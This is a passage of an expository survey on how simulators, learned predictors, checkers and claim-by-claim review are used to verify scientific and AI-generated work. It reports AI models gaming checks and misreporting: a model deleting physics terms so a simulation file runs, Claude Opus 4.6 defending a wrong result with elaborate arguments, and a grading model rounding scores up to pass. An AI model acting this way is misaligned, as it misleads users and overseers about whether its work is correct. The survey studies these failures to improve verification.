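1. A language model answers the question five times. The system splits the answers into atomic claims and merges duplicates.
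2. It gives each claim a confidence score based on how well the five answers support it.
3. A model reads the simulator's handbook and decides whether the simulator can test the claim.
4. A model turns the question into settings for the simulator. The system rejects any setting that has an unknown name or a value out of range, and then runs the simulation.
5. A model compares the output with each claim that has low confidence and that the simulator can test, and corrects the claim if they disagree.
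6. The system drops claims that still have low confidence and writes a final answer from the rest.

To calculate confidence, the system treats the answers and claims as points in a network, with a line between an answer and each claim it supports. A claim's confidence is the number of other points divided by the sum of its distances to them, counted in lines. Suppose there are five answers and 20 claims. A claim that all five answers support is one line from each answer and two from each of the other 19 claims. The distances add up to 43, so its confidence is 24/43, or 0.56. For a claim that only one answer supports, the distances might add up to 75, giving a confidence of 0.32. Only the second claim is a candidate for checking, because its confidence is below the cutoff of 0.4.

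One climate question is how much the city of Chaiwu will warm between 1994 and 2041 if emissions rise by certain amounts, and whether that change is modest (under 1°C) or significant. The simulator gives 1.08°C, so SimulRAG would correct both the number and the label in a low-confidence claim of modest, 0.6°C warming.

Xu and colleagues compared SimulRAG with simpler methods that also received the simulator's output but used it to write or revise the whole answer. SimulRAG's answers contained 30.4% more correct claims than those of the best simpler method, and the share of claims that were correct was 16.3% higher. Both figures are relative improvements, averaged over three subjects and two language models.

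The results depended on which claims were checked. On the influenza questions, Xu and colleagues let GPT-4o check 45% of the claims and measured the result with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. Picking claims at random gave 0.66, and picking those with the lowest confidence gave 0.70. Adding a scope test, which left out claims that the simulator couldn't test, raised this to 0.82. The scope test excluded 35% of climate claims, 41% of influenza claims and 50% of traffic claims. Checking every claim instead of 45% added only 2.2 points on average.

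The confidence rule fails when all five answers contain the same mistake, because the claim then gets a high score and never goes to the simulator. The coding agents described earlier made this kind of repeated mistake when they misread a task the same way five times.

The results also measure agreement with the simulator more than truth. The reference answers came from the same simulators, and the model that corrects the claims is instructed to assume that their output is completely accurate. The climate and influenza "simulators" are emulators, learned models that imitate slower simulations. If the climate emulator's figure for Chaiwu were 0.1°C too high, the true warming would be modest, but both SimulRAG's answer and the answer key would describe it as significant. Another simulator might give a different figure because it is built on different assumptions, as Yang, Li and Rodríguez (2026)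 point out in *Simulate, Reason, Decide*.

### Predictors trained on experiments

Many questions in biology have no accepted equations that would answer them, such as whether suppressing the gene AARS in a certain line of liver cells will change the activity of the gene ATAD2B. A laboratory can answer that question, but not the many thousands of questions that training a language model requires.

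In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues use predictive models of cells instead. In one version, they train a small neural network on experiments in three cell lines and have it predict the results in a fourth. They then use its predictions to reward a language model that answers the same questions. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the reward is 0.8 for answering "yes" and 0.2 for answering "no". They call this soft verification. In hard verification, the reward is 1 or 0, depending on whether the answer matches an experimental result.

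They tested the language models on PerturbQA, a benchmark based on laboratory results, so unlike SimulRAG's, this answer key is independent of the predictor. The last column of the table follows from the paper's figures:

| Source of the reward | Real effects found | Non-effects recognised | "Yes" answers that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (the original model) | 53% | 52% | 15% |
| Predictions | 87% | 91% | 60% |
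| Experiments | 87% | 94% | 72% |

The model trained on predictions found as many real effects as the one trained on experiments but raised more false alarms. The difference between 91% and 94% matters because only about 14% of the gene pairs have a real effect. In 1,000 pairs, each model would find about 122 of the 140 real effects, but the model trained on experiments would raise 49 false alarms and the one trained on predictions would raise 81. A laboratory that followed up every "yes" from the model trained on predictions would waste two tests in five.

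A judge shouldn't treat a predictor's score of 0.8 as a pass. If the predictor is well calibrated, about eight in ten claims with that score are true, and the score doesn't show which eight. If a report makes ten independent claims that each score 0.8, the chance that all ten are true is about 11%.

The judge also has to test the calibration, for example by collecting laboratory-tested claims that scored about 0.8 and counting how many were true. If 60 out of 100 were true, a score of 0.8 means a 60% chance of being true. A predictor that did well on familiar cells may still be overconfident about a new type.

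Training can discard the uncertainty that the score expresses. *Reasoning with cells*, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's announcement of its model, describes the rewards as proportional to the likelihood that an answer is correct, but the training procedure described earlier then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a model gives four answers to a question, two "yes" and two "no". If the predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, which become +1, +1, −1 and −1. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, the rewards are 0.55, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.45, which become the same four numbers. A near coin-toss therefore affects training as much as a confident prediction. The actual training also includes small rewards for format and for mentioning relevant terms, which preserve some of the difference, but only when they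 vary between the four answers.

The developers acknowledge that soft rewards could produce an inaccurate model. A predictor's errors are unlikely to be random, since it may be wrong about a whole family of genes in the same way. Hou's experiments with degraded checkers suggest that such systematic errors do far more damage in training than random ones. Adding some experimental results may help correct them. With a fifth of the usual data, rewards from either predictions or experiments alone gave an F1 of 0.64, while a mixture gave 0.72. However, the two sources covered different questions, so some of the gain may have come from more varied training data.

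## Why a simulation that runs can still mislead the judge

A simulation can run without an error and still mislead the judge in three ways. It may solve a different problem from the one the person described. It may solve the right problem but use an incorrect model of the world. Or the answer key and the checker may contain the same mistake, so they agree with each other and reject correct answers.

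### The simulation solves the wrong problem

Suppose an engineer wants to simulate a steel rod with an electric heater inside. One end stays at a fixed temperature and air cools the other. The temperature T follows the equation

ρc ∂T/∂t = ∇·(k∇T) + q,

where ρ is the density of the steel, c its heat capacity and k its conductivity. The left side is the rate at which each point stores heat, the first term on the right is the heat flowing in from neighbouring points, and q is the heater's output. If the simulation file omits the left side, the program jumps straight to the final temperature. It reports no error and the temperature map looks plausible, but the engineer doesn't learn how fast the rod warms up. This is the simulation counterpart of a silent error in data analysis. The physics reward described earlier would catch it by comparing the output with a hidden reference solution, but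 a judge seldom has one.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, describe a check that needs only the intended equations. It works on input files for MOOSE, an open-source program that simulates heat, fluids and stresses. A MOOSE file consists of named blocks, and each block of the type called a kernel adds one term to an equation. A program can therefore rebuild the equations from the file without running the simulation:

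1. It reads whether the file specifies a steady or a time-dependent solution.
2. It looks up each kernel in a table that lists the corresponding term, and sets aside any kernel that the table doesn't cover.
3. It reads the starting conditions, the conditions at the boundaries and the coefficients.
4. It matches variables by the terms that act on them, so it makes no difference whether the file calls the temperature "T" or "u".
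5. It compares the result with the intended equations, item by item.

The fidelity score is one minus the weighted share of items that fail:

score = 1 − (total weight of the failed items) / (total weight of all items).

In a simplified version of the rod problem, the items might be the time term (weight 4), the conduction term (3), the conditions at the two ends (2 each), the value of the conductivity (1) and the heater (0.7). The total is 12.7. Single mistakes would give these scores:

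| Mistake in the file | Failed weight | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time term missing | 4 | 0.69 |
| Cooled end held at a fixed temperature | 2 | 0.84 |
| Conductivity ten times too low | 1 | 0.92 |
| Heater missing | 0.7 | 0.94 |

Song and colleagues count a file as wrong if it scores below 0.85. They weighted each kind of error by how much they judged it usually matters. With these weights, a simulation of a heated rod passed even though it had no heater.

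They tested language models on 220 simulation requests, for which experts had written correct input files. In one condition, a model wrote a file and then tried to repair it using feedback from running it. In the other, the model first listed the equations it thought the request called for, wrote the file from that list, and then received a report of any mismatch between the two. The same supporting software fixed routine problems, such as missing default settings, in both conditions. The percentages are shares of all 220 cases:

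| Model and feedback | Ran | Ran and scored at least 0.85 | Ran but solved the wrong physics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, execution | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4, execution | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4, equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, execution | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

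About half of the files that ran were wrong with execution feedback, compared with about a third with feedback on the equations. Files counted as having run if they started solving before the first error or showed no error within two seconds, so some might have crashed before producing anything that could mislead a judge.

Part of the improvement came from listing the equations before writing the file. In a separate experiment without the supporting software, Claude averaged 0.744 when it wrote the file directly, 0.800 when it listed the equations first, and 0.816 when it also received the mismatch report. For the other two models, the report improved scores more than the list did.

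Repair guided by execution can also make a file worse, because the easiest way to remove an error is to delete the block that caused it. One file for a problem about elastic materials referred to a property it had not defined. The model deleted the stress terms, after which MOOSE could read the file, but it contained no physics and its score fell from 0.61 to 0. In another test, Song and colleagues gave a model 20 problems with several interacting processes and asked for minimal files that would run. MOOSE accepted 16 of the files, compared with 4 when the model wrote them in the ordinary way. One request was for a two-dimensional simulation of carbon spreading through a hot steel part, but the accepted file simulated temperature in one dimension and left out the carbon.

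### What the fidelity score leaves out

A simulation can use the right equations and still give inaccurate numbers. It divides an object into a mesh of small cells, and the results may be far off if the cells are too large. The solver, which refines its answer in rounds, may also stop too early. The fidelity score does not account for either problem.

The score also misses many errors in material values, especially when a file defines a value in one block and uses it through a chain of others. Of 766 imperfect files that models wrote directly, 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or materials, and these files scored 0.94 on average. To test how much such errors matter, Song and colleagues ran 30 pairs of correct and altered files. Every simulation converged, but some files with a wrong coefficient scored close to 1 despite producing results far from the correct ones. A second score, which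 compares material values directly, identified 32 files out of 176 that had nearly the right equations but the wrong materials.

Feedback on the equations may even have made the coefficients worse. Claude's score for terms rose from 0.742 to 0.924, but its score for coefficients fell from 0.745 to 0.633. The coefficient score also fell for the other two models. Some of this drop may come from the scoring program, which marked at least one coefficient wrong because it found text where it expected a number.

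The most serious gap is that the check can miss the model's misreadings of the request. Outside a benchmark there is no expert's file, so the check compares the simulation with the model's own list of equations. If the model takes "air cools the right end" to mean that the right end stays at air temperature, the list and the simulation file contain the same mistake, and the score is perfect. The percentages in the table do count such misreadings as errors, because Song and colleagues calculated them from the experts' files.

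A judge can catch some of these errors with a calculation that doesn't depend on the simulation. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no experience of MOOSE used GPT and Claude models to simulate graphene growing on copper from methane gas. In one version, the gas entered the tube at 14.6 metres per second. The error remained through 13 more prompts because the test at that stage checked the shape of the flow and not its speed. A judge can calculate the correct speed in a few lines. Gas was supplied at 100.5 cubic centimetres a minute, measured at 0°C and atmospheric pressure. In the tube, the pressure was about 950 times lower and the gas entered at 27°C, so it expanded to about 1,750 cubic centimetres a second. Dividing by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres gives 3.45 metres per second.

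Another test is to switch off part of the physics. Without a reaction at the copper surface, the methane should stay evenly spread, but the simulation showed less of it near the copper, where a real reaction would use it up. The cause was a transport term that ignored changes in gas density. After the researchers corrected it, the difference between the methane entering and leaving fell below 0.01%.

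A later version of the simulation conserved mass almost to rounding error but still covered the copper with graphene about 200 times too fast. Claude Opus 4.6 defended this result over three prompts, with increasingly elaborate physical arguments. A person eventually found the errors by checking the simulation's terms by hand. This is a single case study, but it suggests that a judge should not accept a model's explanation of a surprising result as a check on that result.

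### The oracle is wrong about the world

A judge can't check the equations when the oracle is a predictor trained on data, because it has none to compare with the intended ones. The judge might use a second predictor instead, but then has to decide what to do when the two disagree.

Minot, Friedensohn and Weber (2026) ran into this problem in *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design*. They were designing nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to bind to PD-L1, a protein that several cancer drugs target. Each design starts from a scaffold, the part of the fragment that stays fixed, and software designs the loops that touch the target. A learned model called ESMFold2 then predicts how the nanobody and PD-L1 fit together and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1.

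The search began with equal numbers of designs on six scaffolds. At intervals it copied the partial designs that scored well and dropped those that scored badly, with weights proportional to exp(score/τ) and τ between 0.1 and 0.25. At τ = 0.1, a design that scores 0.8 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one that scores 0.6, so a modest bias in the predictor can redirect much of the search. Eventually, 53% of the search was on one scaffold. When the researchers tested the finished designs with a second predictor, AlphaFold2-Multimer, no design on that scaffold passed, because the two predictors placed the nanobody differently against its target.

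The disagreement doesn't show which predictor was wrong. Minot and colleagues also tried a search that dropped half of the scaffolds after each round according to their AlphaFold scores. That avoids work on designs that would fail the final AlphaFold test. But because the search and the final test both used AlphaFold, the procedure would not reveal the error if AlphaFold scored a scaffold too highly.

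Both programs give a confidence score for a predicted arrangement of two proteins. A high score doesn't guarantee that the nanobody binds tightly or is stable enough to use, which a laboratory test would measure.

Laboratory results also show that judges should expect little agreement between predictors. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applied several predictors to a large set of designed proteins that a laboratory had already tested for binding, and kept the 1% of designs that each predictor scored highest. The predictors found largely different sets of real binders, and only a small fraction of the binders were in the top 1% for several predictors at once. A judge who accepted only designs that every predictor scored highly would therefore reject many that bind.

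Agreement between predictors can also mislead, because a search that optimises one predictor's score may find proteins that exploit quirks a related predictor shares. This is a practical risk because designers use these scores both to define success and to steer the search, as *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) describes.

The scores are still useful for choosing which designs to send to a laboratory, but when few designs bind, a high score is a poor basis for claiming that a particular one does. *VibeProteinBench* (2026) tested a score cutoff of 0.8 on 200 pairs of proteins with known laboratory results. The cutoff accepted 94.1% of the real binders, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on binders and non-binders, was 80.0%. It therefore rejected only about 66% of the non-binders. If 10 designs in 1,000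 really bind, the cutoff would accept about nine of them along with about 340 that don't, so fewer than 3% of the accepted designs would bind.

### The checker and the answer key share a mistake

Developers usually test a checker by confirming that it accepts a reference solution. This test does not expose an error that the checker and the solution share. Suppose a problem asks how long a stone takes to fall 20 metres, taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared. The distance is ½gt², so the answer is 2 seconds. If the developer forgets the ½ when deriving the answer and uses the same derivation in the checker, both give 1.41 seconds. The checker therefore accepts the reference solution and rejects every correct answer. In training, it would reward only answers that repeat the developer's mistake.

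*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the developers of a family of open language models, reports this problem. A coding agent turned questions from websites and research papers into 9,220 science tasks, each with a reference solution and a checker. Another model attempted each task four times. If it failed all four times, the task could be usefully hard or its checker could be broken. When a task only appeared to be hard, the most common cause was a mistake shared by the reference solution and the checker.

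Their remedy is to forbid the reference solution and the checker from sharing any code that derives the answer, and to add a third check that substitutes the expected answer back into the original problem. For the stone, ½ × 10 × 1.41² gives 10 metres instead of 20, which exposes the error. But the substitution has to use the right law. If the author believed that the distance was gt², 10 × 1.41² would give 20 metres and seem to confirm the wrong answer.

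The developers also submitted empty, malformed and wrong answers to every checker and required it to reject them all. This test guards against false accepts, but a checker that also rejects every correct answer can pass it.

If all four attempts give the same "wrong" answer, the checker may be at fault, but the attempts can also share a mistake. In one materials task, all four attempts divided by 1,000 instead of multiplying when converting a quantity from GPa⁻¹ to TPa⁻¹. Correct answers can also fail over trivial differences in form, as described earlier. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct and had most often been rejected for reasons like this.

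The MOOSE benchmark has a similar weakness, because it uses the same program and table to rebuild the equations from both the expert's file and the model's. If the table describes a kernel wrongly, the same error appears in both sets of equations, and they match. Song and colleagues tried to prevent this by auditing each request together with the expert's file and the rebuilt equations.

A developer can also write the checker without using a reference solution. *Veritas* (2026) has a language model write one from the task description alone, so errors in the reference solution cannot carry over to the checker. But if the same model also writes the reference solution, it may misread the task the same way both times.

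## Sorting a report into checkable claims and judgment calls

Each of these checks settles one kind of claim, but a report mixes many kinds, often in a single sentence. Before running anything, a judge has to work out what the report claims and what would settle each claim. The procedure has five steps:

1. Extract every statement that the report presents as true, and note where it appears.
2. Cut compound statements into atomic claims.
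3. Name the evidence that would settle each claim, such as the printed numbers, the data, the code or earlier studies.
4. Assign a check if a program can compare the claim with that evidence, and a person or a model if it can't. Many claims need both.
5. Record a status for each claim: supported, contradicted, left to judgment, or could not be checked.

The judge names the evidence first, because a judge who starts from the available checks will tend to skip claims that no check covers. The cancer benchmark SEER-Repro and the simulator-based system SimulRAG both carry out parts of this procedure.

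### An invented report, claim by claim

Suppose a report on a drug for a lung infection reads: "We studied 412 patients. Those who received the drug recovered 3.1 days sooner (t = 2.4, p = .017), and the difference was stable after adjusting for age. The drug caused the faster recovery, and hospitals should adopt it. This is the first study to show the effect."

| Claim | What a program can compute | What is left |
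|---|---|---|
| The study had 412 patients | The number of different patients in the data | Whether the authors included the right people |
| Treated patients recovered 3.1 days sooner | The difference between the two averages | Whether "recovered" has a sensible definition |
| t = 2.4 and p = .017 | p from the printed t, and t from the data | Whether this test suits the study |
| The difference was stable after adjusting for age | The adjusted difference | How much change still counts as stable |
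| The drug caused it | Whether treatment followed a random allocation list, and how the groups differed beforehand | Whether something else could explain the difference |
| Hospitals should adopt the drug | The cost per day of faster recovery | Whether the benefit is worth the cost and side effects |
| This is the first study to show the effect | A search for earlier studies | Whether an earlier study showed the same effect |

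Several checks need only the printed numbers. Two groups with 412 patients in total give 410 degrees of freedom. With that many, a t that rounds to 2.4 gives a p-value between .015 and .019, so the reported .017 fits. Dividing the 3.1-day difference by 2.4 gives a standard error of 1.29 days, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.6 days. If each group had 206 patients, the standard deviation of recovery times must have been about 13 days. If the paper reports a standard deviation of 5 days, at least one of its numbers is wrong, because t would then be 6.3.

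The claim about age can be checked only after someone chooses how much change still counts as "stable". Suppose a program calculates that the adjusted difference is 2.6 days, which is 16% smaller than the unadjusted one. A judge who allows a 20% change will accept the claim, but one who allows only 10% will reject it.

Even the recommendation has a part that a program can calculate. If the drug costs $620 per patient and shortens recovery by 3.1 days, the hospital pays $200 for each day of faster recovery. Whether that is a good use of the money depends on what else the hospital could buy. One earlier study is enough to refute the claim to be first, but a search that finds none is weak support for it because the search may have used the wrong terms.

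### What cutting can lose

Every number in this report could be right even if the drug did nothing. Suppose doctors chose who received it, and mild cases take 10 days to clear up on average and severe cases 20, with or without the drug. If 124 of the 206 treated patients and 60 of the 206 untreated patients had mild cases, the averages are 14.0 and 17.1 days. The treated patients recovered 3.1 days sooner on average because more of them had mild cases. Adjusting for age won't remove this difference if severity is unrelated to age.

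A judge who counted the claims separately would pass the first four out of seven, even though the conclusion that matters to a hospital is false. The judge therefore needs to record which claims depend on which others and treat the step from "recovered sooner" to "because of the drug" as a claim that needs its own evidence.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split into smaller claims. Evidence is mixed on whether splitting claims improves fact-checking. The survey also notes that a logically sound claim can mislead, because readers infer more than it states. The problem is smaller for arithmetic. VeriFin, which compares financial claims with companies' filings, accepted none of 600 false claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

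Cutting a report into claims can also remove context that a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast about electric cars in which a guest supports government regulation. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker who finds that Smith opposes regulating AI may judge it false. For four extraction methods, they restored the missing context to each claim and searched the web for evidence again. With Google as the search engine, this changed the verdict on 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the method.

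It is also unclear how finely to split a statement. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about California's ban on plastic bags contains the claim that California exists. A practical rule is to split a statement only if its parts need different evidence or could receive different verdicts. In the drug report, "t = 2.4 and p = .017" can stay together when the judge is recomputing p, but "the drug caused it and hospitals should adopt it" has to be split.

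### Telling checkable claims from vague ones

Metropolitansky and Larson built Claimify, a system that uses a language model to pick out the checkable content of each sentence. It drops a sentence if the context doesn't settle what the sentence means. They tested it against labels that three people gave to 6,490 sentences from a chatbot's answers on general topics. Claimify agreed with the labels on whether a sentence contained a checkable claim 91.8% of the time, and five other methods using the same model scored between 64% and 82%. About 63% of the sentences contained a checkable claim, so the weakest methods did little better than calling every sentence checkable.

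The people's agreement score rose from 0.44 in their first practice round to 0.72 in the final round, after they discussed their disagreements. On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 91.8% therefore measures how well Claimify matches the rule that one group agreed on.

For *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) needed claims about scientific advances that they could score as true or false. They had a model reject any yes-or-no question whose underlying claim was too vague or underspecified to have a definite answer. Human reviewers checked questions about 200 advances and judged 93.7% of the yes-or-no questions the model had kept to be sound. For other formats, the figures ranged from 85.8% to 96.8%. These figures don't show how many usable claims the model rejected.

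The instructions in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) let a model treat even "more suitable" or "more viable" as checkable in an objective context, such as an economic or physical comparison. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) adds a category for ambiguous statements, which sound factual but lack a detail such as the place or the technology. A claim that the drug is "more suitable for older patients" could therefore be checkable, vague or ambiguous, depending on which instructions the model follows.

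A vague word can become checkable once someone sets a numerical limit for it. Suppose the drug report had added that side effects were "comparable", with 14 cases among the 206 treated patients and 10 among the 206 others. The rate is 1.9 percentage points higher in the treated group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 points lower to 6.5 points higher. The data support "comparable" if a rise of up to 8 points is acceptable, but not if the limit is 5 points. The limit depends on how serious the side effects are, and the judge should set it before seeing the result.

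### FactReview

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out the whole procedure on research papers. A language model lists the claims, splits them by the rule above about evidence and verdicts, and tags each one with the evidence it needs. Four agents then examine earlier literature, derivations, code and experimental design. Another agent runs the paper's code for claims that only a run can settle. A run counts as evidence only if it used the dataset, measure and model that the claim refers to.

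Each claim receives one of four statuses:

- Supported, if the evidence is sufficient
- Flawed, if there is a problem that no explanation from the authors could remove
- Questioned, if the authors might be able to resolve the doubt
- Unverified, if there is too little evidence to decide.

A model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and a program then sets each claim's status by fixed rules. By default, a claim is marked "Supported" only if at least two-thirds of the tests that apply to it support it, so a claim with four tests needs support from at least three. A lenient setting requires only one supporting test. Under either setting, a claim with an unresolved contradiction cannot be marked "Supported".

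Yue and colleagues tested the system on 300 papers, in which annotators had identified 4,033 sound claims and 3,050 that were flawed or questionable. They compared it with several alternatives, including OpenAI's Codex with the same instructions:

| Method | Sound claims marked Supported | Problem claims marked Supported |
|---|---:|---:|
| FactReview | 77.6% | 6.8% |
| FactReview, lenient setting | 84.7% | 10.4% |
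| FactReview, with a model setting the status | 80.9% | 12.4% |
| Codex | 81.7% | 15.3% |

A program should apply known rules to recorded evidence. In the third row, the model had the same evidence and the complete rules but applied them itself, and it accepted nearly twice as many problem claims as the program did. It also did worse on both measures than the program's lenient setting, so leniency alone doesn't explain the difference.

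Running code helped FactReview less than searching the literature did. Only 28 of the 300 papers had a code repository. FactReview completed at least one experiment for 14 of them and got a result relevant to a claim for eight. Without any runs, the share of problem claims it accepted in those 28 papers would have risen from 6.5% to 8.0%. Removing the literature search cut the share of problems found across all 300 papers from 76.4% to about 62%. Most of FactReview's verdicts therefore depend on a model's reading of the evidence, even though a program makes the final decision.

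One paper, about generating 3D city scenes from text, contained 116 claims. It credited one component with the largest improvement in image quality, but its results showed that removing this component worsened the quality score by 4.49, while removing a different one worsened it by 15.38. Comparing these two printed numbers was enough to find the error. Checking another claim, that the text instruction controls the scene, required running the program. FactReview requested a "university campus" and then an "industrial district", and the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the scene. A model that assessed the paper in a single call had marked this second claim as supported.

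Many claims remain unverified even after careful work. In the 60 papers for which annotators listed every claim, they left 1,900 of 7,300 (26%) unverified. Two annotators who worked independently on 500 claims gave the same status to 82.6% of them. In a separate study, graduate students who reviewed papers without help left 53.6% of their claims unverified.

Students found an average of 9.4 known problems per paper in 25 minutes when they had FactReview's report, compared with 5.6 in 96 minutes when they worked alone. The comparison may favour FactReview, because annotators built the list of known problems by correcting and extending claims that its software had extracted.

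### Asking authors to list their claims

FactReview has to find the claims in finished prose. Chen (2026), in *Review the Code, Not the Story*, proposes that authors submit their claims as a list, along with their code and data. For each claim, the list names the script that tests it, the measure, the methods to compare against and the expected direction of the result. The journal or conference runs the scripts and gives reviewers a table of claims and evidence. Authors can correct the code or the list but can't edit the table.

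Chen's invented example is a program that schedules traffic on a network:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It reduces delays when traffic comes in bursts | The script ran with five random seeds, on artificial traffic only | Scoped |
| It maintains the flow of data when the network loses packets | The script ran with three seeds, and one comparison method failed at the highest loss rate | Partial |
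| It works on real 5G networks | The authors supplied no script or data | Unsupported |

"Scoped" is a useful addition to the usual statuses because it lets a judge accept a claim within the conditions the authors tested. In the drug report, "treated patients recovered sooner" might be true of these 412 patients but untested in others. Chen has not built the system, so there are no measurements of how well it works. The proposal leaves human reviewers to judge how important a problem is and whether a simplified model is acceptable.

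In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the paper with a package of linked files that software can read. A package can earn a seal at up to three levels. At the first, a program checks that every claim has the required fields and that every link between claims, experiments and code points to something that exists. At the second, a model judges whether the evidence fits the claims. At the third, an agent reruns the central claims on a small scale without seeing the reported numbers. It tests only whether the results go in the claimed direction, and claims that would exceed the computing budget to rerun are marked unverified. Human reviewers judge significance, novelty and taste.

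Liu and colleagues tested the second level by planting five faults in each of 23 packages:

| Planted fault | Found by the model (of 23) |
|---|---:|
| A claim that cites an experiment that doesn't exist | 23 |
| A claim that recommends an approach recorded as a failure | 23 |
| A narrow result stated as a universal one | 23 |
| A claim with no statement of what would refute it | 21 |
| An experiment linked to a claim that doesn't exist | 5 |

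The model missed 20 of the 115 faults, all of them missing fields or broken links. The rules for the first level cover both, so a simple program should catch all 20 in seconds. The model was looking up the evidence for each claim, so it never reached experiments that weren't linked to a real claim.

The model's grades were also less reliable than its findings. In 17 of the 23 packages, it rounded its average score up just far enough to pass. In 22 packages, it called the claim based on a failed approach a critical fault but gave 3 or 4 out of 5 where the scoring guide called for 1 or 2. Liu and colleagues conclude that a program should calculate the grade from the model's list of findings. This conclusion fits FactReview's results. For the third level, they report how often agents reproduced results (64.4%, with harder tasks counting more), but not how often a false claim would fail.

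### MechEvalAgent and human experts

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) compared a system of this kind with human experts. The system, MechEvalAgent, evaluates research on how language models work internally. It reads the report, runs the code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether the findings hold for new models or data. It marks each item on a checklist as pass or fail. Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, and had experts complete the same checklists.

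The system agreed with the experts on more than 80% of items. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts had identified, plus 51 they had not. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the system usually took under half an hour for the agents' projects and about an hour for the human ones.

Finding some of the extra failures required running the code. One project reported a correlation of 0.66, but the system got 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which was not disclosed. Other failures could be found just by comparing the conclusion with the result. In one report, the conclusion was that the evidence "strongly supports" a hypothesis, although the key measure was −4.2%. The experts also caught errors that the system missed. In one project, the agent had presented a figure of +0.13 as an average over a set of tasks, although it came from a single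 translation task.

The human assessments are a weak basis for comparison because the three experts co-wrote the paper and only one of them assessed each project. The system also made three attempts at every item and recorded a failure if any attempt found one, which tends to produce more failures than a single attempt would.

When Bai and colleagues stopped the system from running code, or let it see only the report, agreement with the experts fell to about 45%. Part of this drop may come from the checklist, which allowed only pass or fail. A judge that can't run the code can't tell whether it works, and the restricted versions marked too many items as failed. With a "could not be checked" option, they might have given fewer wrong verdicts and left more items undecided.

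Several disagreements were about what the checklist meant. One item was whether a finding extends to a new model. The system sometimes passed this item after confirming that the new model's early layers played a similar role, but the experts considered that check too shallow. Running more code can't resolve this kind of disagreement, because both sides accept the run's result.

### Deciding which claims are central

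Testing every claim usually takes too many resources, so a judge also has to choose which ones to test first. FactReview retrains models only for claims it marks as central, meaning those that directly support a paper's main contribution. Liu and colleagues select claims that a paper's authors list as contributions or flag as important, and claims on which many others depend. Counting dependencies is mechanical once someone has recorded them, but authors can influence selection under the other two criteria by leaving a weak claim off the list.

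In the drug report, ranking claims by how many others depend on them would put "recovered 3.1 days sooner" near the top, because the claims about age, cause, adoption and novelty all depend on it. A hospital deciding whether to buy the drug would rank "the drug caused it" first. If doctors gave the drug mainly to patients with mild cases, a judge who treats the 3.1 days as central would pass the report and one who treats the cause as central would fail it, even though the status of every claim is the same.

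## How reliable judgment is where the checks run out

A program can calculate what a drug costs for each day of faster recovery, but somebody has to judge whether that is worth paying. Most verdicts on scientific work include some such judgment. Researchers have started to measure how much of a verdict depends on judgment and how often the judges are right.

### How much of a preference can be put into words

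Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including computer code, mathematics, academic papers and jokes. They also recorded how people had received each text, for example whether a conference accepted a paper or how many readers voted for a story. They defined 42 prediction tasks and built three kinds of predictor, though only 28 tasks have results for the last kind:

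- programs that measure the text or, for some code, run tests on it
- the same programs plus written criteria that a language model scores, such as whether a proof justifies every step
- a language model trained on the texts and their outcomes, which can learn patterns that nobody has put into words.

Each predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 0.5. To find the share of a preference that words can express, the researchers subtract 0.5 from the scores of the second and third predictors and divide the first result by the second. For votes on short stories, this gives (0.665 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5), or 57%. These are five of the tasks:

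| What the predictor has to predict | Programs | Programs and criteria | Trained model | Share expressible in words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Which mathematics answer a questioner accepts | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Which jokes readers vote for | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Which code changes a project accepts | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Which papers other researchers cite most | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
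| Which short stories readers vote for | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

The share by field is at least 85% for code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% for humor, creative writing and peer review. Single tasks can fall well outside their field's range, as the code changes do. A language model or a program generated most of the criteria or selected them from existing lists, so criteria that an expert wrote for the task might express more.

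The first column makes programs look more useful than they are. Of the 940 measurements behind it, only 17 test whether something works, and all of those come from running tests on code. Nearly all the others are statistics such as the length of a text or how easy it is to read. Spangher and colleagues then built proper checks wherever they could, but outside code and mathematics these rarely had anything to check:

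| Check | Share of texts it applies to |
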